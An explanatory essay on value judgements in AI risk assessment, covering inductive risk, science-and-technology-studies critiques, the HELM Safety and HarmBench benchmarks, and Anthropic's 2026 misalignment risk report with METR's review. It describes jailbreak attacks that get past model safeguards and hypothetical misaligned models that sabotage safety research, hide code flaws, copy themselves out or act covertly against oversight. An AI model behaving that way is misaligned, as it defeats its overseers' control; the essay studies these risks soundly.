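# Is AI risk assessment a political choice or a neutral science?

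## How value judgements can enter a risk assessment

Risk assessment means estimating what harm could occur, how severe it would be and how likely it is. Environmental and health agencies have relied on it for decades, and governments and AI companies now use it to help decide which AI systems reach the public and with what safeguards. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do. People who run these tests tend to describe their work as measurement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), for instance, lists better metrology, the science of measurement, among the field's needs, so that results are precise and repeatable.

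Sheila Jasanoff, Brian Wynne and J. Benjamin Hurlbut work in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. They hold that deciding what counts as a risk is partly a moral and political act. If they are right, a company that assesses an AI system is also making choices on behalf of everyone the system affects, and it is fair to ask who authorized it to make them.

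Some terms are not in dispute. A harm is damage to something people value, such as health or privacy. Severity is how bad the damage would be, including how many people it would reach, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. An acceptable risk is one that somebody is willing to put up with, usually in return for a benefit. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses a borrowed definition, in which risk concerns the consequences of an activity for "something that humans value". In its example, an untested diagnostic model can pose a bigger risk when used on many patients than on one, because more health and life is at stake. The definition of risk therefore refers to values, and few people object to that. People disagree about whether the rest of the assessment is fact-finding once they have said what they value.

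On the standard view, assessing a risk can be kept separate from managing it. Experts assess the risk, and politicians and regulators decide what to do about it, including whether to accept it. The classic source for this view is the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), which the US Congress commissioned after critics had attacked federal decisions on saccharin, asbestos, formaldehyde insulation and other substances. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, wrote in the covering letter that the basic problem was "the incompleteness of data", and that the report recommended no radical reorganisation of the agencies. The report therefore separated two kinds of work more than two kinds of office. Eleven years later, the Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still treated the 1983 report, by then known as the "Red Book", as the source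 of the prevailing paradigm. The division is appealing because a minister shouldn't press a toxicologist to find fewer tumours, and expertise in toxicology gives no one special standing to decide how many tumours a town should tolerate.

### The cost of being wrong

The best-known philosophical argument against a clean line between science and value judgements is thirty years older than the Red Book. Richard Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) argues that scientists make value judgements when they accept or reject hypotheses. Rudner conceded that the usual arguments, that scientists choose topics they care about and are only human, were weak, because a defender of neutral science can reply that neither fact affects the reasoning from evidence to conclusion. His own argument concerns that reasoning. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist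 who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, with the consequences that follow from each error.

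Rudner argued in words, but the arithmetic is short. Suppose a developer must either call a model safe and release it, or withhold it, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. C is the cost of withholding a model that was in fact safe, D the cost of releasing one that was in fact dangerous, and correct decisions cost nothing. Releasing then has an expected cost of p × D, and withholding an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. Releasing is the cheaper course whenever

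p < C / (C + D).

Someone who thinks a wrongful release is nine times as bad as a wrongful delay has a C:D ratio of 1:9 and a threshold of 10%. Someone who thinks it is 999 times as bad has a threshold of 0.1%. If both see the same test results and arrive at the same estimate of 3%, the first will call the model safe and the second will not, though neither has made a mistake about the model. At that estimate, the verdict depends on whether D is more than about 32 times C, which test scores can't show. Evidence still matters, because the two would have agreed if the estimate had been 40% or 0.01%.

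Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, used the same kind of expected-value reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. In his example, a physician deciding whether to give a child polio vaccine and a vet deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey need different levels of assurance that the batch is free from active virus, so a single verdict of "accepted" can't suit both. Using the strictest user's standard doesn't help, because the verdict is then wrong for everyone else. Jeffrey concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should report the probability and leave the decision to people who know what they mean to do with it. On this view, an AI risk assessor would report the 3% and let others decide how to act on it.

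Rudner anticipated the reply that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting a hypothesis. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% accepts the hypothesis that it is 3%, and so must still decide how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either. He granted that the objection was one of the strongest against his view and that such difficulties "may be fatal" to it, but he denied that they could save Rudner's view.

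Jeffrey seems to have the better case about how to report risk. Publishing "3%" rather than "safe" lets people with different values disagree openly about whether the risk is acceptable, instead of settling the question for them. But his proposal doesn't address the judgements made in producing the 3%. In *Values in Science*, the philosopher Heather Douglas describes a study in which researchers dosed rats with dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for cancerous changes. Toxicologists read some of the slides differently in three sets of evaluations over 12 years, and redoing the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars. Whoever labelled an ambiguous slide risked either a false alarm or a missed cancer, and had to choose a label before there was any probability to report. A tester who must score a chatbot's ambiguous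 answer as harmful or harmless faces the same kind of choice.

One objection is that all of science should use a single standard of proof. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1960 that scientists should apply shared canons of inference, such as simplicity and explanatory power, and ignore the social consequences of error. Douglas answers that working scientists already vary the standard, and with good reason. Particle physicists can demand extremely strong evidence because little is lost by waiting, while doctors facing a deadly disease with no treatment have to accept weaker evidence. And because the public tends to believe scientists and act on what they say, a scientist who gives no thought to the consequences of error is negligent.

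*Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* quotes Douglas as writing in 2009 that "Values are not evidence; wishing does not make it so." To keep values from replacing evidence, Douglas distinguishes two roles they can play. A value plays a direct role when it is itself the reason for a choice, as when a researcher refuses an experiment because it would hurt animals. It plays an indirect role when it only helps to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, given how bad each kind of error would be. Douglas allows both roles in choosing projects and methods, but only the indirect role in weighing evidence. Under this rule, a tester may ask for another thousand trials because a wrong "safe" verdict could kill people, but may not score the answers leniently because the launch is next week.

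An outside observer can find it hard to tell the two testers apart. Kevin Elliott (2013), in *Douglas on Values*, found the distinction ambiguous. Douglas reports his worry that it might concern either the logical role a value plays or only whether the consequences are intended. She says it concerns the logical role, and suggests checking whether the person's claims change when new evidence reduces the uncertainty. That check works better on a long public controversy than on a private test that a company ran once. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault Rudner's original argument, but she defends his conclusion on practical grounds for scientists who advise policy makers.

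In *Values in science and AI alignment research*, Leonard Dung applies the argument to alignment research, by which he means the empirical study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. He calls it "strongly value-laden", more so than most sciences, for two reasons. The first is that inductive risk is high, because the methods are young, errors are likely, and companies and regulators act on the results. The second is that the field relies on what the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls mixed claims, which are empirical statements in which the definition of some variable depends on a value judgement. "This training method makes the model less harmful" is a mixed claim, since it is true or false only relative to some view of what harm is. In an influential 2022 paper on training models with human feedback, Bai, Jones and colleagues let crowdworkers judge which answers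 were helpful and harmless, and regarded that as sufficient for exploring "technical alignment".

Dung takes seriously the reply that researchers could state their results conditionally. They could say, for example, that if "harmless" means what these crowdworkers rate as harmless, then the method reduces harm. The value judgement would be confined to the assumption, and the rest would be ordinary science. Dung answers that, whatever the merits of this in principle, researchers mostly don't do it. None of the abstracts of the empirical alignment studies he surveys labels an assumption as ethical or normative, though he surveys only a selection of papers and says that confirming the pattern would take a full review of the literature. Researchers could change this habit, but a harder problem would remain, because someone would still have to choose which assumptions are worth testing.

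### Who sets the question

The argument from inductive risk is about how much proof a hypothesis needs once someone has proposed it, for example that a drug is lethal or an AI model is dangerous. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) start earlier, with framing, or the choice of which questions, causes and harms to include in an assessment.

In *The Songlines of Risk*, Jasanoff (1999) proposes that officials in industrial societies can perceive a vague threat only once it is expressed in the terms of formal risk assessment. Her title comes from Bruce Chatwin's account of the Aboriginal Australian belief that ancestors sang the land into existence, and she compares risk assessment to those songs. She identifies three assumptions in this kind of assessment.

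Value judgements can enter through assumptions about causation. The classic American model of cancer risk is based on exposure to a single suspect substance. It rarely accounts for chemicals acting together, and it plays down facts such as smoking among asbestos workers or the vulnerability of children. These simplifications make risks look smaller, but the framing doesn't reliably favour one side. Jasanoff also cites the biochemist Bruce Ames, who argued that natural chemicals in food matter more than most industrial ones, which would make the substances regulators usually suspect look less important.

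Assessors also make a value judgement about agency when they decide whether to attribute danger to things or to people. They tend to choose things, because things are easier to control. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, the physicist Richard Feynman made headlines by showing that a rubber seal lost its resilience in the cold. The official commission went on to blame a management structure that kept engineers' concerns from senior managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later traced the failure to an organisational culture in which no one saw the full picture. Even an accurate risk assessment of the seal would have missed most of these causes.

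Finally, value judgements can enter through the treatment of uncertainty. Jasanoff accepts that quantifying uncertainty is useful, but says it hides a political choice about what to do with the unknown. She compares two papers from the early 1990s. In Britain, Wynne and Sue Mayer urged scientists to admit that science cannot know some things, while the American ecologist Simon Levin urged colleagues to quantify more boldly so that science would keep its place in decisions. Jasanoff attributes the difference to national traditions of justifying policy.

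Jasanoff also says that talk of risk "implicitly empowers some people as experts" and shuts out others as irrelevant or incompetent. She disagrees with Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, who argued in 1992 that public fear and political pressure had led US agencies to spend heavily on negligible risks. He wanted a small, prestigious and somewhat independent body of experts to bring consistency. Jasanoff counters with the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which came under fierce attack in the early 1980s and had to open up its scientific advice to regain credibility. That is decent evidence about trust, but it doesn't show that open procedures get the toxicology right more often, or settle whether Breyer was right about misdirected spending.

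Jasanoff calls the wider thesis co-production, meaning that people make knowledge and social order together, and each shapes the other. The Red Book is a fair example. Agencies under attack needed a scientific footing for their decisions. Separating assessment from management gave them one, and also determined who would count as an assessor. *The Songlines of Risk* is about chemicals and long predates today's AI, but its argument is easy to apply here. Evaluators who ask whether a *model* is dangerous treat it much as the old cancer studies treated a substance, and leave out the company's management and the customer's circumstances.

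### Sheep, surprises and Asilomar

The most concrete STS case is about sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, where rain in May 1986 brought radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident down on the hills. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers about what followed. Scientists first said there would be no effect. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, expecting the ban to last about three weeks. After three weeks it extended the ban indefinitely, and some 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restriction when Wynne wrote, years later.

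The forecast was based on observations of alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium and keep it out of plants. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so roots took it up again and the sheep kept eating it. Officials and scientists also made mistakes about farming. Officials advised keeping lambs longer on the cleaner valley grass, but there was so little of it that, one farmer said, the valley would "be reduced to a desert in days". To test whether a mineral called bentonite would lock up the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots. Farmers warned that sheep used to open fells would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead, but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reason the farmers had given.

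The farmers could catch the mistakes about fences and grass, but not the one about caesium chemistry. Some ecologists told Wynne's team that they had known about the chemistry and that the government had ignored them. Many farmers also suspected that the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear complex. Scientists flatly denied this, citing the ratio of two caesium isotopes, but later conceded that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from sources that included weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site. The original error was an assumption about soil that nobody had flagged as an assumption, and the people able to challenge it had no hearing in the advisory system.

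Andy Stirling, a British scholar of science policy, sorts such failures by whether there is some basis for assigning probabilities and whether the possible outcomes are well defined. He calls the situation *risk* when both hold, *uncertainty* when the outcomes are clear but there is no basis for probabilities, and *ambiguity* when there is some basis for probabilities but it is unclear what the outcomes are or how to compare them. *Ignorance* is the lack of both, and his example is the ozone hole, which nobody had rated unlikely because nobody had thought of it. The formula for releasing a model uses a p and a D. Under uncertainty there is no defensible p, under ambiguity people dispute what goes into D, and under ignorance the harm that matters isn't in the calculation. Stirling advises bringing in more perspectives as a matter of rigour, since outsiders may know of possibilities that the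 experts have missed.

Hurlbut examines who gets to draw up the list of possibilities. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, mostly molecular biologists, met with a few lawyers and journalists at Asilomar, California, to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA, which involves splicing genes from one organism into another. Scientists had voluntarily paused some of the research. The participants agreed on containment rules under which it could resume, and the main US funder of medical research turned these into guidelines the next year. Paul Berg, who led the effort, credited its success to a focus on plausible risks that technical experts could address.

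Critics object to that focus. J. Benjamin Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the meeting's real legacy is a model of scientific self-regulation that protected researchers' autonomy in the short run but eventually led to distrust. The agenda included laboratory leaks but not the wider social and commercial consequences of genetic engineering. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, note that assurances about containment did little to calm the fights over genetically modified food in the 1990s.

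Blue and Hogan extend the criticism to the Asilomar AI principles, 23 voluntary commitments that came out of an invitation-only meeting at the same site in 2017. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, organised the meeting. Blue and Hogan argue that the process set the agenda around the distant future, kept the public out and strengthened industry's hold on AI governance. They overstate some of this. They describe much of the meeting as being about ways around regulation, yet one session they quote was about how to update laws and treaties to keep pace with AI. The institute also called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models, which industry was unlikely to want. Blue and Hogan's criticism of the guest list is better supported, since the organisers chose the people who wrote down what AI's risks were, and the principles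 contain little about who bears a given risk or who gains from it.

### Values and error

These value judgements do not make risk a matter of opinion. Jasanoff sometimes sounds like a relativist, as when she calls risk something "constructed out of history and experience by experts and laypeople alike", but her own examples suggest otherwise. She says that newer models of cancer are more realistic than the ones they replaced, which makes sense only if there is something for a model to get right. Caesium stayed in the Cumbrian grass whatever anyone valued, and the three-week forecast was false. The same reasoning applies to the released model. C and D reflect values, and so does the decision about what "dangerous" covers. But once people have fixed that meaning, an assessor who reports 3% when good evidence points to 30% has made a mistake that changing C and D cannot correct.

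Values can enter an AI risk assessment through four decisions. The first is which harms count. The second is how to measure them, where the worry is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. The third is how much evidence is enough, which was Rudner's point. The fourth is how much risk is acceptable, which is sometimes decided by setting a risk threshold, a level above which a developer may not build or release a system. The 1983 division of labour gives only the fourth decision to risk managers and leaves the other three to assessors.

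## What the HELM Safety benchmark measures

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Its builders must decide which harms count and how to measure them. Researchers at Stanford University launched HELM Safety in November 2024. It is a good benchmark to examine because anyone can download its item-by-item results. It gives each model a single score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for models that seem less risky.

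A model's HELM Safety score is the plain average of its scores on five datasets (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). BBQ has multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. One describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing and asks which is the likely bomber, and the correct answer is "I don't know". SimpleSafetyTests has 100 plainly harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb. AnthropicRedTeam has nearly 39,000 attacks from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully. XSTest mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that look alarming, such as how to "kill" a running program, to catch models that refuse too much. HarmBench has harmful requests on subjects from phishing emails to chemical weapons.

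Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade the answers on every dataset except BBQ. Kaiyom and colleagues chose them partly because other candidates refused to grade some answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of one weak model's answers to HarmBench, mostly because it wouldn't engage with harmful text. Both judges are also ranked on the leaderboard, so each helps grade its own answers. Kaiyom and colleagues warn that HELM Safety can't be used to call any model safe, since it doesn't cover every risk.

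### From an idea to a number

Critics doubted this kind of test well before HELM Safety existed. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea of construct validity from the social sciences into the debate about fair algorithms. A construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, so researchers have to infer it from things they can observe, and the inference can be wrong. For example, COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, counts people as reoffenders if the police arrest them again within two years, although arrests also depend on where the police look. Jacobs and Wallach add that people who seem to be arguing over formulas for fairness often disagree about what fairness is, and that putting these "debates about values" in mathematical form makes it harder for the people affected to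 join in.

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made a related complaint in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* about benchmarks that researchers treated as measures of general ability, such as ImageNet, which tests object recognition in photographs. A benchmark contains only what its makers chose or happened to have, so a high score can't support a claim about vision or language in general.

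Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, turn these complaints into a four-level procedure. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word such as "safety". The systematised concept is the explicit definition a tester adopts. The instrument is whatever applies that definition, including the grading instructions and the rule for adding up results. The measurements are the numbers it produces.

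HELM Safety's instrument and measurements are easy to find, but its definition of safety isn't. Kaiyom and colleagues name six risks (violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception), based on a taxonomy of AI developers' acceptable use policies. This list doesn't specify whether a model does harm by explaining how a famous fraud worked, so the answer depends on the two judges and their grading instructions.

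Wallach and colleagues think that machine-learning researchers often skip the definition in this way. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, which Branford and Kraft (2026) cite in *The Benchmark Trap*, supports them, finding that more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or none. A missing definition also affects who can take part, because many more outsiders can argue about a definition than can check grading code. In one of Wallach and colleagues' examples, a tester defines what counts as text that demeans social groups, and members of those groups point out that the definition omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

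Researchers can check whether benchmarks for the same concept rank models similarly without first settling how to define that concept. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks for the same concept often agreed only weakly, which could mean that some are bad tests or that their makers defined the concept in different but defensible ways. Differing definitions are a weaker explanation for the result on BBQ, a test of bias. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy, the measure HELM Safety uses, resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. BBQ makes up a fifth of the HELM Safety score, so that fifth may partly reward reasoning ability.

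### Searching for a single trait

HarmBench is the most informative of the five datasets, because it still separates good models from bad ones. To write it, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise the use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of them then used the summary as a guide for writing requests that they judged would violate laws or widely held norms. They aimed for behaviours that "most reasonable people" would not want from a public model.

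In October 2026, Stewart, Botter and colleagues published *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, an audit of what the dataset measures. They asked whether a single trait, a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain its results. This trait is their own hypothesis. HELM Safety's builders never said they were measuring it, but it's a natural way to read the score. Three of the other datasets might also have measured it, but nearly every model passed nearly every item on them. Their average pass rates were between 92% and 94%, compared with 67% on HarmBench.

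The audit covered 81 models and 398 items, and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simple form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P(pass) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the strength of the model's tendency to refuse, b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If there is one trait, one θ per model should be enough. Stewart and colleagues fitted the equation to 80% of the results, predicted the remaining 20%, and repeated this with five different splits. They then did the same for versions with several traits.

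They scored the predictions by log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual result shrinks. Constant 50:50 guesses would score 0.693. The best single-trait version, which also allowed for a minimum chance of passing, scored 0.322. A version with separate traits for direct requests, requests set in a longer context and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. The single-trait version typically gave the true result a probability of about 72%, and the three-trait version about 77%. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five splits. Grouping the items by HarmBench's seven subject areas instead gave 0.255, which is hardly any better.

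Models' scores for direct requests and for requests in context correlated at 0.785, but copyright scores correlated with these at only 0.451 and 0.603 respectively. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it in training, while refusing a dangerous request depends on how the model responds to danger. When they removed the copyright items, two traits still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 for two traits, 0.293 for one). All the correlations were positive, so models that refuse one kind of request tend to refuse the others, but the score mixes that shared tendency with other things.

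A second test compared developers. If HarmBench measured only refusal, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same overall tendency to refuse should be equally likely to pass any given item. Stewart and colleagues found 13 items where they weren't. When they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests, only one such item remained. They don't conclude from this that the single score had created the differences, because they estimated each narrower ability from the same items they were testing, which could have hidden real differences between the companies.

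The comparison also calls for caution because it rests on 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, and models from one company resemble each other. The grades come from HELM's two judges, whereas HarmBench's original method uses different classifiers, including one that detects copied text. Google funded the audit and employs three of its eight authors, though Google's models weren't part of the comparison between developers. The newest models date from November 2025, and no newer ones will be added because HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy* ended new evaluations on 1 June 2026.

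### Copyright and chemical weapons in one average

An average can be useful even if its parts don't measure one trait. A school can average marks in French and physics without believing that they reflect a single talent, but it has to decide how much each subject counts. In HarmBench, the choice of how many items to write for each kind of harm set the weights. In the audited data, 100 items concern copyright and 56 concern chemical or biological harm, so copyright carries almost twice the weight.

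Suppose one model answers every request about chemical and biological weapons and drugs but refuses everything else. It passes 342 of the 398 items and scores 0.86. A second model answers every request for copyrighted text, refuses everything else, and scores 0.75. The first model ranks as safer even though it helps with nerve agents. The order would reverse only if each chemical or biological item counted for more than about 1.8 copyright items. Most people would probably set the ratio far higher, but a publisher's lawyer choosing a model for the office might not.

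Mazeika and colleagues wrote 100 copyright items to test a distinct kind of behaviour, and they say that their subject areas roughly follow recent regulation and high-profile lawsuits against AI companies. Nothing suggests that they meant to rank copyright above weapons. Copyright isn't among the six risks that Kaiyom and colleagues list. It entered the HELM Safety average through HarmBench, and the number of items determined its weight.

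### How often and how bad

Many other benchmarks leave out how serious a harm is. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks for *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had defined in advance, and 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of passes and failures. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between more and less severe harms. Of those, 14 give a principled reason for their severity grades, such as earlier research or an industry standard. The others rely on their authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

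A failure rate also isn't the likelihood of harm in use, because some requests are much more common than others. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence,

where prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024, using refusal rates from one benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of the results they print don't follow from the formula. They give about 0.0115 for violence and 0.0012 for sexual content, but their own inputs give 0.0015 and 0.0090. The table below uses the recalculated values.

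| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Answered requests per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 153 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 901 |

Violence is this model's weakest area when judged by refusal rates alone, but after the correction for exposure, sexual content is the weakest by a factor of 5.9. These numbers are rough because they assume that the model refuses ordinary users as often as it refused the test prompts. Better data on real conversations could improve them.

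Which problem to fix first depends partly on a judgement of severity that better data won't settle. Someone who thinks a violent or extremist answer does three times as much harm as a sexual one should still start with sexual content, but someone who thinks it does ten times as much should start with violence. The order reverses at about six times, and the refusal rates and prevalences don't measure how much worse one kind of answer is than the other. Leaving severity out is also a judgement, because it treats all the answers as equally bad.

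### Tests without a setting

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, raises a more basic objection in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). Khlaaf argues that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without saying what it is for, because the likelihood and severity of a hazard depend on the setting. Aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, never a "generic" vehicle, and a self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use of a model. By that standard, HELM Safety supplies at most some evidence for a risk assessment that someone else still has to do.

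This seems right for a hospital or bank deciding whether to use a model. It is less useful to a developer releasing a model to the public, because a person who wants to build a weapon will ignore the intended use. A test that is not tied to a particular setting can at least show that a model gives dangerous answers to anyone who asks.

Khlaaf also objects to the AI field's use of the term "red teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to it. In AI, the term usually means probing a model for harmful outputs, which Khlaaf would call boundary or stress testing. Using the cybersecurity term can make this probing sound more rigorous than it is.

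Red-teaming results also depend on the attacker. Kaiyom and colleagues ran nine models on HarmBench twice, once with plain requests and once with text that an automated method had added to get past the models' safeguards. Scores fell by 26% on average, but GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 0.90 to 0.60, while the small Llama 3 8B dropped only from 0.73 to 0.63. GPT-4 Turbo was clearly safer than Llama 3 8B against plain requests but slightly less safe against the automated attack, and a different attack could produce another order.

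The results also depend on what counts as a failure. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how much text a model could generate moved the attack success rate by up to 30% under older scoring methods. They fixed the length so that people could compare results, which is a sensible technical repair. Stewart and colleagues had to choose a pass mark, and they passed an answer only if both judges gave it full marks. An answer with one mild lapse therefore failed, as did a complete recipe for a bomb. A strict rule lowers the chance of calling a harmful answer safe but raises the chance of calling a safe answer harmful, so the choice is partly about inductive risk.

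### What better methods can fix

Many evaluators accept much of this criticism and treat it as a list of problems to fix. In 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangerous behaviour, called for a "science of evals", with methods rigorous enough for people to rely on the results. Desai, Stewart and their colleagues take a similar approach. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks is unlikely to exceed 28%. Navaie also concedes that no finite set of tests can assure the safety of a general-purpose system.

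In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers took a position between Apollo's and Khlaaf's. They proposed evaluating AI at three layers: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For medical misinformation, that could mean testing whether a model gives false advice, then whether patients believe it, and then whether trust in doctors declines. The framework keeps benchmarks such as HarmBench but confines them to the first layer. It addresses part of Khlaaf's objection because the other two layers need real users and settings, but someone still has to decide which effects on society are worth measuring.

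A single result from a test of hiring software can involve both a technical fault and a choice. A common rule treats a tool as unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* reviewed hiring tests and found that researchers gave no estimate of variability for three quarters of the results. Statisticians know how to estimate variability. But the 80% threshold comes from legal precedent, and no evidence so far shows that it identifies unfairness better than 70% or 90% would.

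HELM Safety could be divided up in the same way. Testers could replace the datasets that almost every model passes, check the two judges against human graders, stop using BBQ accuracy as a measure of bias and report copyright separately. People with very different values could agree on all of these changes but might still disagree about whether copyright belongs in a safety score, or how many copied passages are as bad as one answer about nerve gas. So far, company policy writers, the HarmBench researchers and the Stanford team that chose a plain average have settled such questions.

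HELM publishes its results item by item, so others can apply their own weights. This resembles Jeffrey's view that scientists should report a probability and leave the decision to others. But changing the weights can't account for a harm that no item tests.

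## Anthropic's 2026 risk report and the question of acceptable risk

Some developers publish assessments that combine benchmark scores with many other kinds of evidence to reach a verdict on risk. In a 186-page assessment published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that, as of 15 July, catastrophic risk from its models' misalignment was low. A misaligned model is, roughly, one that works towards ends its developers would object to. The assessment mainly concerned Mythos 5 and a somewhat stronger model, called only Model 2, that Anthropic kept for internal use. Anthropic was worried that such models, if misaligned, might skew safety research, hide flaws in code or copy themselves to outside computers while working inside an organisation that relies on them.

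### How Anthropic argues that the risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims. It divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across most situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each of these, it treats risk as a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm expected if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

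Five of the claims are that some of these factors are low. Two more are that the list of eight ways a model could cause a catastrophe is sufficient, and that the risk of someone deliberately engineering misalignment is low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its parts.

The remaining claim, which Anthropic puts first, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic concedes that if this is false, many of the other claims fail too. A small product of probabilities is reassuring only if the probabilities don't all rise together. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model without covert capabilities has a 2% chance of serious hidden misalignment and that safeguards would miss 30% of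 the harm, for a product of 0.6%. For a model with covert capabilities, the figures might be 20% and 90%, for a product of 18%. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of covert capabilities should then put the overall figure at about 2.3%, nearly four times the first.

Some parts of the argument depend on values. Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic wrote for the model. Dung would count a statement about how often misaligned computation occurs as a mixed claim. The scope of the threat also changed. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) included models that make "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations", but the August version leaves out honest mistakes. Mowshowitz thinks this is an error, because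 much of the damage in a recent incident at OpenAI was incidental to what the models were trying to do.

The rating was partly a decision about how cautious to be. In February, Anthropic had called the risk "very low but not negligible". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised the rating to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz says the August claims still support a rating of "very low", and that Anthropic chose the higher one because it had become less certain. He thinks that was the right choice.

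### METR's two verdicts

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

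These verdicts are compatible because they apply different standards of proof. A best guess only needs to be likelier than the alternatives, while confidently ruling something out takes stronger evidence, for the reason Rudner gave. A reviewer who is 90% sure that the risk is low can give "low" as a best guess and still think a 10% chance of error is far too high when the error could be catastrophic. Quoting only the first verdict therefore means choosing the weaker standard, perhaps without noticing.

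METR had drawn the same distinction in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research, the danger that AI makes technical progress too fast for society to cope with. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

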